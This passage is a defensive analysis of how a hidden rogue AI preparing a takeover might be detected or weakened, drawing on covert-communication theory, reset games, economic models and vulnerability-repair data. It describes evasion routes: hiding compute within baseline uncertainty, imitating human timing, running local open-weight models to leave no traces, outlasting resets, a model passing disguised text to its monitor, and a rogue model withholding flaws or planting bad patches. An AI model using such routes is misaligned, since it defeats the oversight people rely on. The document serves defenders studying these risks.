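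### The square-root law

Covert radio communication has a similar limit. In 2013 Bash, Goeckel and Towsley studied a sender who hides a message in background noise while an observer listens for a transmission. They proved that the sender can get only about √n bits through in n uses of the channel. If the sender tries to send more, either the observer can detect the transmission or the receiver can no longer read the message reliably.

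Steady hidden activity becomes easier to detect over longer periods because random fluctuations partly cancel out when added up, while the hidden activity keeps accumulating. Suppose a data center's daily use typically fluctuates by 1,000 chip-hours, and its operator knows the normal average exactly. Over 100 days, the total typically fluctuates by √100 × 1,000, or 10,000 chip-hours. An intruder using 100 chip-hours a day would add the same amount, which would be hard to distinguish from chance. Over 10,000 days, the total typically fluctuates by 100,000 chip-hours, so the intruder could hide ten times as much in total but only 10 chip-hours a day.

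If a rogue AI's preparation followed this law, time would again favor the defender. The attacker in the growth model doubled its strength every two months, but under a square-root limit, the hidden total doubles only when the elapsed time quadruples. A total of 100 units after one year would reach 200 after four years and 400 after 16. A defender that grew by any steady percentage would pull further ahead each year, even if it never found the attacker.

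The law depends on the observer knowing the baseline exactly. *LPD Communication* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) lists conditions under which researchers have found that a sender can keep sending hidden information at a steady rate. This may be possible if the observer is unsure how strong the noise normally is, if the observer does not know when the transmission begins, or if a third party adds noise.

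Suppose the data center uses about 100,000 chip-hours on a normal day, but its operator cannot tell whether the true average is 100,000 or 101,000. An intruder could then use 1,000 chip-hours a day indefinitely. After 10,000 days it would have used 10 million, a hundred times what the square-root law allows. More observations would not help, because the operator already knows the total but not what it would be without an intruder.

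With a margin of 1%, the amount of computing an intruder can hide also doubles when normal use doubles. The intruder would keep a constant share of the defender's resources, so time would favor neither side. Whether that is safe depends on how much the intruder needs. One percent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025 would be more than enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's.

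A defender that keeps relearning what is normal from recent data may also gradually treat an intruder's activity as normal, much as Israeli analysts got used to Egyptian drills before the 1973 war. Keeping an older record for comparison helps, but only if legitimate work has not changed much since that record was made.

The comparison between radio signals and AI activity is loose. Thermal noise in a receiver is random in a well-understood way, while computer use follows working hours, product launches and fashions. The observer in the proof hears everything on the channel, but companies log only part of what happens on their machines. The value of a radio message is also roughly proportional to the number of bits in it, whereas a rogue AI could gain more from one administrator's password than from a million hours of chip time. The law is therefore a better guide to covert computing on a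 well-measured cluster than to the theft of access or the growth of knowledge.

Unlike the listener in the proof, defenders can also test an agent in staged situations. *Covert Bayesian Quickest Change Detection* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a defender probes a system to quickly detect a change in its state while hiding the probes from a listening adversary. Having to hide the probes restricts the defender as well.

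### What somebody could watch for

The mathematics assumes that the defender already has something informative to observe. Bollinger and colleagues used 14 interviews and a literature review to identify what a defender might observe of an AI system outside human control. They focused mainly on observers without access to companies' internal records. They list 12 traces and rate each on how feasible it is to monitor and how much it would reveal.

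| Trace | Feasibility | Value for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts in which users report defiant or manipulative AI behavior | High | High |
| Work far more thorough, or more skilled, than its purpose calls for | High | High |
| Network traffic to companies that run AI models | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that conceal what a system is doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections or copies | Low, but high with regulators' access | High |
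| Purchasing records, budgets and filings that show an institution drifting | High | Medium |
| Public code repositories and leaked keys | High | Medium |
| Databases of AI incidents | High | Medium |
| Security records of suppliers | Medium | Medium |
| Recurring habits in how agents set up websites and servers | Medium | Medium |
| Odd chains of decisions | Medium | Medium |
| Activity at a pace no human could keep up | Medium | Low |

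These ratings are expert judgments, and nobody has tested them against a real case of lost control. Only three of the 14 specialists were asked about behavior and four about infrastructure, so some ratings rest on very few opinions. The fifth trace, unexpected connections or copies, is one of the three that Bollinger and colleagues most want monitored, but cloud companies hold most of the evidence for it in private records. One interviewee thought it "deeply unlikely" that companies would share such data voluntarily and saw regulation as the only realistic way to get it.

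The three specialists on behavior agreed that an AI's output is the best thing to watch. Human intruders are short of time and tend to do the minimum, while an AI may do far more than its task requires or use the skills of a state intelligence service against a trivial target. Both signs fit an agent that pursues an assigned goal too aggressively, as the agents at Hugging Face did. They are weaker evidence about a patient AI with long-term plans, because it need not show either sign.

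All three doubted that timing would help much with detection. Software can reveal itself by working through the night or finishing in milliseconds what takes a person an hour. But one of them pointed out that an agent with plenty of time could divide a large task into ordinary steps that take about as long as a person's would, without intending to deceive anyone. The other two expected a capable AI to imitate human timing deliberately. Timing may still expose systems that are careless about it, as the agents at Hugging Face were.

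The most capable models need more chips than most organizations have, so a few large companies run them. An AI that relies on such a model has to send its requests to one of those companies, wherever the rest of its software runs, which is why traffic to model providers rates highly as a detection signal. One interviewee, a cybersecurity director, called monitoring this traffic "the single most reliable detection strategy available today".

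Bollinger and colleagues repeat that judgment in their own summary, which gives a good deal of weight to one person's opinion. They rate the feasibility only as medium because so many software developers now use these models that heavy traffic is not evidence of anything suspicious, and because an outsider can see that a machine contacted a provider but not what it asked. The provider can see much more, but some business customers can switch off the logging of their requests and answers. A provider looking for a rogue customer would still face the rare-event problem, with many legitimate agents for every suspicious one.

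An AI that runs an open-weight model on hardware it controls sends no requests or payments to a provider. Bollinger and colleagues conclude that such a system leaves almost no traces that outsiders can see. Someone with access to the machine could still record which files and programs the AI uses. Without that access, the only evidence may be a report from someone who dealt with the AI and noticed something strange.

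One interviewee was reassured by how limited the models on cheap home computers are, but that reassurance may not last, because some small open-weight models did well in the Palisade experiment. Hosting larger models locally is harder for an attacker because it requires chips that somebody may be tracking. Chip records and traffic monitoring therefore partly cover each other's gaps, and an AI would have to avoid both.

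### Better detectors and a moving baseline

A security engineer interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues spent years trying to automatically flag abnormal behavior on servers and in browsers, but said "we never really succeeded at that". In his experience, hand-compiled lists of known attack patterns worked better. The rare-event calculation helps explain why, since almost everything unusual on a large network is harmless. But such lists cover only attacks that somebody has already seen, and nobody has yet seen a rogue AI prepare for a takeover. For that reason, another interviewee considered anomaly detection the best available method against a new threat.

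AI gives defenders two ways to do better than that engineer did. One is to have AI review the evidence first. Bollinger and colleagues argue that any workable system must do this, because human investigators take hours or weeks and could not read all the evidence in time. People would then judge only what the AI had flagged. If it could reliably clear 99% of the thousand daily false alarms in the earlier example, three analysts could handle the remaining ten.

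The defender can also shorten the detection delay by getting more information from each observation. Older monitoring tools mostly count things such as connections, logins and bytes, while a language model can read an agent's whole transcript and judge whether its actions suit its task. By Lorden's rule, ten times as much information per day cuts the delay to a tenth. The exact formulas give a smaller but still large improvement, from 168 days to 37 with one false alarm every 1,000 days.

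The main objection is that AI also changes what detectors have to treat as normal. Companies keep giving agents new tools and permissions, and each change makes last year's records a poorer guide to normal behavior. This makes even a large increase in incidents hard to interpret. In the transcript study, incidents rose almost fivefold in five months, during which developers released at least nine new agents or models suited to agent work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues cannot tell whether the rise occurred because AI systems became more inclined to scheme, more people used agents, or users became readier to report what they saw.

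Records that might settle such questions are scarce. According to one of the specialists, the teams that respond to computer attacks do not record whether an attack involved AI, because it makes no difference to stopping it. Another thought it futile to distinguish agents from people by technical traces, as both increasingly use the same devices and accounts. He would watch for harmful activity and work out later who is behind it. That is sensible advice for a company under attack, but it delays attribution, which the defender must also complete within the warning time.

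An agent could also deceive an AI monitor. Shaffer Shane and colleagues reproduce a screenshot in which a Claude model appears to have passed disguised text to a second model assigned to summarize its reasoning for the user. The second model refused to cooperate. Nobody has verified the screenshot, and one refusal is weak evidence of how often such an attempt would work. The risk is greater if the monitor and the monitored agent are copies of the same model, since they may share blind spots and, conceivably, aims.

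The balance between these effects depends on what the defender monitors. Suppose an intruder causes unusual connections on an extra 0.9% of days. This gives the defender about 0.0004 units of information a day on a server where such connections normally occur on 10% of days, but about 0.014 units, or 32 times as much, on a server where they normally occur on 0.1% of days. Defenders can keep unusual connections rare by giving each machine or agent one narrow job and a short list of permitted connections.

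A power company can do that for its grid-control computers, whose work changes little from year to year. It is barely possible for an AI company's research cluster, where staff start new experiments every day and agents already write much of the code. Monitoring is therefore likely to be weakest where a rogue AI would find the most compute and the best chance to influence its successors.

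## Defenses that work without seeing the attacker

A power company or an AI developer that has noticed nothing can still weaken a hidden attacker's position. It can undo what the attacker has gained by changing passwords or wiping servers and rebuilding them from clean copies. It can also remove opportunities the attacker has not used yet by repairing software flaws or disconnecting a turbine's controls from the internet. Stockpiles of spare parts and medicine would limit the damage if an attack came anyway.

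### Taking back control without an alarm

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) uses a game to work out how often an owner should reset a system. Two players compete for control of a resource, such as a password, a server or a whole network. Each has a button that gives them control, or keeps it if they already have it. Neither player sees the other press, so a player learns who was in control only by pressing. Each player's score is the share of time they are in control, minus a penalty for each press.

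Suppose the defender resets a server every 30 days and the attacker breaks in every 60, each starting on a random day that the other does not know. The chance that a break-in falls within any given 30-day interval is 30/60, or one half. When one does, it is equally likely to come on any day, so the attacker holds the server for half of that interval on average. The attacker therefore has control 25% of the time and the defender 75%. In general, a defender that moves at least as often as the attacker holds the resource for a fraction

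1 − (attacker's rate) / (2 × defender's rate)

of the time. Equal rates give 50%, and a defender that moves ten times as often gets 95%.

Frequent resets can also persuade an attacker to give up. If an attacker must spend as much on a break-in as ten days of control are worth, it loses against a defender who resets more often than every 20 days, because it would hold the server for less than ten days on average. When both sides play their best, the side that spends more per move gets a net benefit of zero. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore advise defenders to make resets cheap, for example by using virtual machines, which are simulated computers that an operator can delete and recreate from a stored copy.

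A reset that takes little effort may not be enough. In a variant of the game, the attacker can use either a published flaw or an unknown one, and the defender can either patch the machine or reinstall its software. Only reinstalling removes an intruder who used an unknown flaw.

### When the attacker learns the schedule

An attacker can try a stolen password every day and so learn when its owner changes it, but the owner can't learn from the change whether anyone had stolen the old one. If the owner resets everything on the first of each month, the attacker can break in again that day and keep control almost until the next reset. Twelve resets a year then achieve almost nothing. To deter the attacker, the owner would have to reset so often that even a full interval of control is worth less than the effort of breaking in. In the example, that means resetting more often than every ten days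 instead of every 20.

The remedy is to reset at random times. If the defender draws each interval from an exponential distribution, a reset is as likely tomorrow as on any other day, however long ago the last one was, so knowing the past does not help the attacker. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that the attacker's best reply is then to break in at regular intervals or not at all. With x resets per break-in, on average, the defender holds the resource for a fraction

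1 − (1 − e^(−x)) / x

of the time. Two resets per break-in give 57%. That is less than the 75% a regular schedule achieves while it stays secret, but far more than it achieves once the attacker knows it.

A defender can do better by waiting a fixed time after each reset before starting the random interval. In simulations where the attacker lost twice as many points for each break-in as the defender lost for each reset, this raised the defender's score from 0.50 to 0.72. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) applied the game to policies for changing passwords, encryption keys and virtual machines.

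### Resets against an attacker that spreads

FlipIt has one resource, which a player controls completely or not at all. *FlipThem* (Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, 2014) extends the game to several resources, because real systems usually have more than one that an attacker can target. For an AI that spreads, the important quantity is the share of its holdings that resets destroy each month.

If resets destroyed 10% of the attacker's holdings each month, the attacker in the growth model would need about 55 months to catch up instead of 30. Because the defender needs three months to respond, the attacker would have to stay hidden for about 52 of those months. At a constant discovery rate of 5% a month, the chance of staying hidden that long is exp(−0.05 × 52), or about 7%, compared with 26% without resets. If resets destroyed 21% a month, the attacker would never catch up. Measures that only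 raise the strength an attacker needs to win gain the defender much less time. Tripling the required strength delays the attacker by less than five months.

These figures assume that the AI cannot avoid the resets. Companies rarely reset all their servers at once, because that would stop their services, so an AI could copy itself from a machine due for a reset to one that was just reset. Resets also fail if the way in stays open. After OpenAI rebuilt its package store, its agents reached the internet again within hours of the tests resuming.

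The copy a defender uses to rebuild a machine may also contain malicious code. *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (Kumari, 2026) describes how attackers broke into the build system for Ultralytics, a widely available image-recognition package, in December 2024 and added malicious code to four releases. A company that rebuilt its machines with one of those releases would have installed the malicious code itself.

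For an AI that works inside an institution, the equivalent of a reset is a permission that lapses unless somebody renews it. Permissions like this would have forced the defense ministry in the earlier scenario to reconsider each authority to make purchases that it had granted. But managers who find an AI useful may renew its permissions out of habit, and the AI would then keep all of them.

### Prevention as a stock, detection as a running cost

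An owner has to keep repeating resets, whereas some repairs last. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) builds a model around this difference for attacks on banks and payment systems in which both sides use AI. Nagaraj and Lee are economists in the US Federal Reserve system, writing in their own names. The paper is preliminary, and its numbers are illustrative.

The model follows the attacker's capability a and the defender's stock of prevention P:

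da/dt = a(μe^(−θP) − δ)

dP/dt = π − ξa

hazard = Λae^(−θP)

The attacker's capability would grow at rate μ if unimpeded, and it becomes outdated at rate δ. Each unit of prevention slows that growth, with strength θ, by making capability less useful. The defender adds prevention at a steady rate π, but a more capable attacker finds new things to attack at rate ξ per unit of capability. The hazard is the rate at which irreversible disasters happen, and Λ is a constant.

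The defender can also remove a dangerous possibility altogether, for example by revoking a credential or deleting a destructive tool. This has a one-time cost and reduces the hazard from that source to zero however capable the attacker becomes. Detection, by contrast, has to keep up with the attacker. If detection initially costs K per year, the attacker's capability grows at rate g, and the defender discounts future costs at a higher rate r, the total cost is

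K / (r − g).

With K at 0.5 and r at 10%, detection costs 5 against an attacker that does not grow and 50 against one that grows by 9% a year. Removal costs 2 in both cases. A defender with a budget of 8 can no longer afford detection once the attacker grows faster than 3.75% a year.

Most prevention only reduces a risk. If an attacker's capability grows exponentially, the stock of prevention has to grow by a fixed amount each year to hold the hazard steady, whereas detection has to grow exponentially. Prevention's advantage is limited if a more capable attacker keeps finding new targets, because the defender then has to replace an increasing amount of prevention each year.

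The model has a tipping point, which for one set of values lies at an attacker capability of 0.6 and a prevention stock of 1.61. The hazard falls toward zero if the defender starts with enough prevention for the attacker it faces, and rises without limit if it starts with too little. A defender facing a hidden attacker would not know which outcome to expect.

Nagaraj and Lee compare the costs of detection and removal but warn that the two are not substitutes, since in their model detection limits reversible harm and removal prevents irreversible harm. They also assume that detection cannot stop the irreversible act itself, which is reasonable for a payment that settles in a second and nobody can recall. But an AI that prepares for 30 months can be caught at any point before it acts, so their model gives little reason to stop monitoring for preparation.

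Prevention may also discourage an attacker that nobody has identified. In the model, the attacker chooses how much to invest in its capability, and it invests less when prevention lowers the return. Generous and colleagues warn that a rogue AI might be impossible to deter or threaten. A government cannot threaten an opponent it doesn't know about, but an AI can find out for itself that a target is no longer worth the effort. However, an AI that wanted control no matter what it took would look for another target.

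### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Software repair is the largest current test of whether AI can quickly add preventive defenses. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which lets about 50 partner organizations use its model Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month or so. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, which let anyone read and reuse their code and often depend on volunteers.

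By May 22 Anthropic had told the maintainers of those projects about 530 serious flaws, and they had repaired 75. The number of repairs was bound to be low at first, because many of the reports were recent and a repair took two weeks on average. But some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to slow down, and the gap was still wide in Anthropic's November 2 count, which covers flaws of every severity.

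| Stage | Findings | Share of all candidates |
|---|---|---|
| AI flags a possible flaw | 37,966 | 100% |
| Outside security firms review it | 6,376 | 17% |
| Reviewers confirm it | 6,009 | 16% |
| Anthropic reports it to the maintainers | 5,087 | 13% |
| The maintainers acknowledge it | 3,635 | 10% |
| The maintainers repair it | 629 | 1.7% |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers, and some of these may be false alarms. The last row also overstates how much safer users are, because it counts a flaw once a patch has landed, even if no one has installed it, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*.

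Outsiders have doubted these figures. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that Anthropic would not release the details needed to check them. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 repaired flaws in Anthropic's public ledger and 421 on its dashboard. Delay may explain some of the difference, because Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice. Claude also rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

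By Anthropic's own numbers, the backlog is growing. Garrity counted 26,153 candidates in September. By November 2 the total had risen by about 11,800 while maintainers had repaired about 200 more flaws, which is nearly 60 new candidates for each repair.

Expert time is the main obstacle. The maintainers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receive as many as 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. In the past year, 43 of just over 400 vulnerability reports led to a published flaw, but somebody had to read all of them. TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* reports that the developers of curl, a common data-transfer tool, stopped paying rewards for finding flaws because they received too many poor reports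 to handle. Google has suspended a similar program.

Companies that repair their own code have done much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, and customers of Anthropic's Claude Security patched more than 2,100 in three weeks. *Expanding Project Glasswing* says Anthropic will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed.

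Installation is often the slowest step. Kumari cites a study in which half of the flaws in third-party software were still there after 358 days. If the number kept halving at that rate, about 17% would remain after the 30 months that the attacker in the growth model needs.

Publishing a patch can help attackers, including a hidden AI, by showing them where the flaw was. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) describes a flaw that an AI research agent found in remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were exploiting it within a week.

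The same article reports that Google's researchers saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. If defenders could tell which flaws attackers would exploit, they could concentrate on a small share of the backlog. But Google can count only the exploitation that somebody notices. A flaw that an AI was saving for later would be among the other 99.77%, or would not yet be public.

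AI-assisted search should still shorten the life of such a hoard, especially if the hidden AI runs an older model than the defenders do. Garrity notes 18 cases where someone had fixed a flaw before Anthropic reported it, which suggests that different searchers find the same flaws. But each fix counts toward the defender's growth rate b only once it reaches the machines the attacker wants.

### What permanent readiness costs

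A defender that repairs everything without waiting for a warning has to keep doing so every year, including years when nobody attacks. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) describes how much work this can involve. The number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed 622 in a single monthly release, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws Mythos had found. That month, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency, which suggests that hurried patching was breaking things and that a defender can cause some of the damage it fears from an attacker.

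Readiness also decays. Medicines expire, people forget how to use manual controls, and finance departments cut spending that has had no visible result. The United States used up most of the N95 masks in its national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and had not replaced them when Covid-19 arrived. Generous and colleagues suggest a distributed system of rapid countermeasures against chemical and biological weapons, but note that governments have been reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never materialize. Governments resist Clausewitz's advice to always stay armed for the same reason.

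Nagaraj and Lee's equation for prevention omits this decay, since only the attacker erodes the stock. Suppose the stock also loses a fraction d of its value each year. It can then never rise above π/d, however long the peace lasts. With their value of 0.3 for π, a decay rate above about 19% would keep the stock below 1.61, the level at which the attacker's capability stops growing. Even a small attacker would then eventually get ahead. Repairs that stay in place, such as a deleted tool or a disconnected control system, are therefore worth more in a long peace than training or supplies that somebody has to renew.

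Much of this work also helps with ordinary problems. Patches stop criminals, backups help after a fire, and a grid operator can use spare transformers after a storm. A company can therefore justify these defenses without believing in rogue AI, and is less likely to cut them after a quiet decade. It will still tend to spend too little, because Nagaraj and Lee show that when a break-in at one firm can spread to others, each firm ignores the protection it gives its neighbors. They see this as a reason for regulators to require a minimum level of protection.

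### An attacker on its own machines

Resets work only on systems the defender controls. If a rogue AI runs an open-weight model on a server it rents under a false name, no bank or power company can wipe that server. The cloud company could, but the AI, as a paying customer, would reload its files and continue. No one can reset what the AI has learned, either. In FlipIt, every break-in takes the same effort, but an AI that had already mapped a network could probably break in again with less.

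Resets still matter to such an attacker if it must enter the defender's systems to win. An AI on a rented server that wanted to shut down a power grid would need working access on the day it acted, and each reset could force it to start again and risk discovery. Repairing flaws and disconnecting controls also hinders it, wherever it runs. The defender can do much less against an AI that gathers money or computing power entirely outside the defender's systems, where only chip records, banks or cloud companies might limit its growth.

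### Repairs made by the AI under suspicion

The organizations in Project Glasswing depend on an AI model to find flaws in their software. If that model were the rogue, it could report most of the flaws it found and withhold the rest, or write a patch that fixed one flaw and introduced another. A rogue AI inside Anthropic might also be able to read and use the company's list of possible flaws not yet reported to the maintainers, which had more than 30,000 entries on November 2.

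The shortage of human reviewers slows repair, but those reviewers are also the people most likely to catch a dishonest repair. If companies made up for the shortage by letting the same AI find flaws, fix them and approve the fixes, repair would be faster but would lose that human check.

Using a different model as the reviewer preserves part of the check. Nagaraj and Lee warn that if a whole industry used one AI model for monitoring, every firm would have the same blind spot, and they want supervisors to encourage variety. Using different models helps less if they learned from similar data, or if one developer's AI helped build another's.

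Defenders can also check results without trusting whoever produced them. Two teams can build a program from the same source code on separate machines and compare the files, which would expose tampering like that in the Ultralytics case, but not a flaw in the source code itself. An owner can keep copies of important software from before the AI had access to it, though restoring them also restores their old flaws. Physical measures depend least on AI, since an engineer can disconnect a turbine's controls or store a spare transformer without using it, but a company can protect only a small part of what it owns this way.
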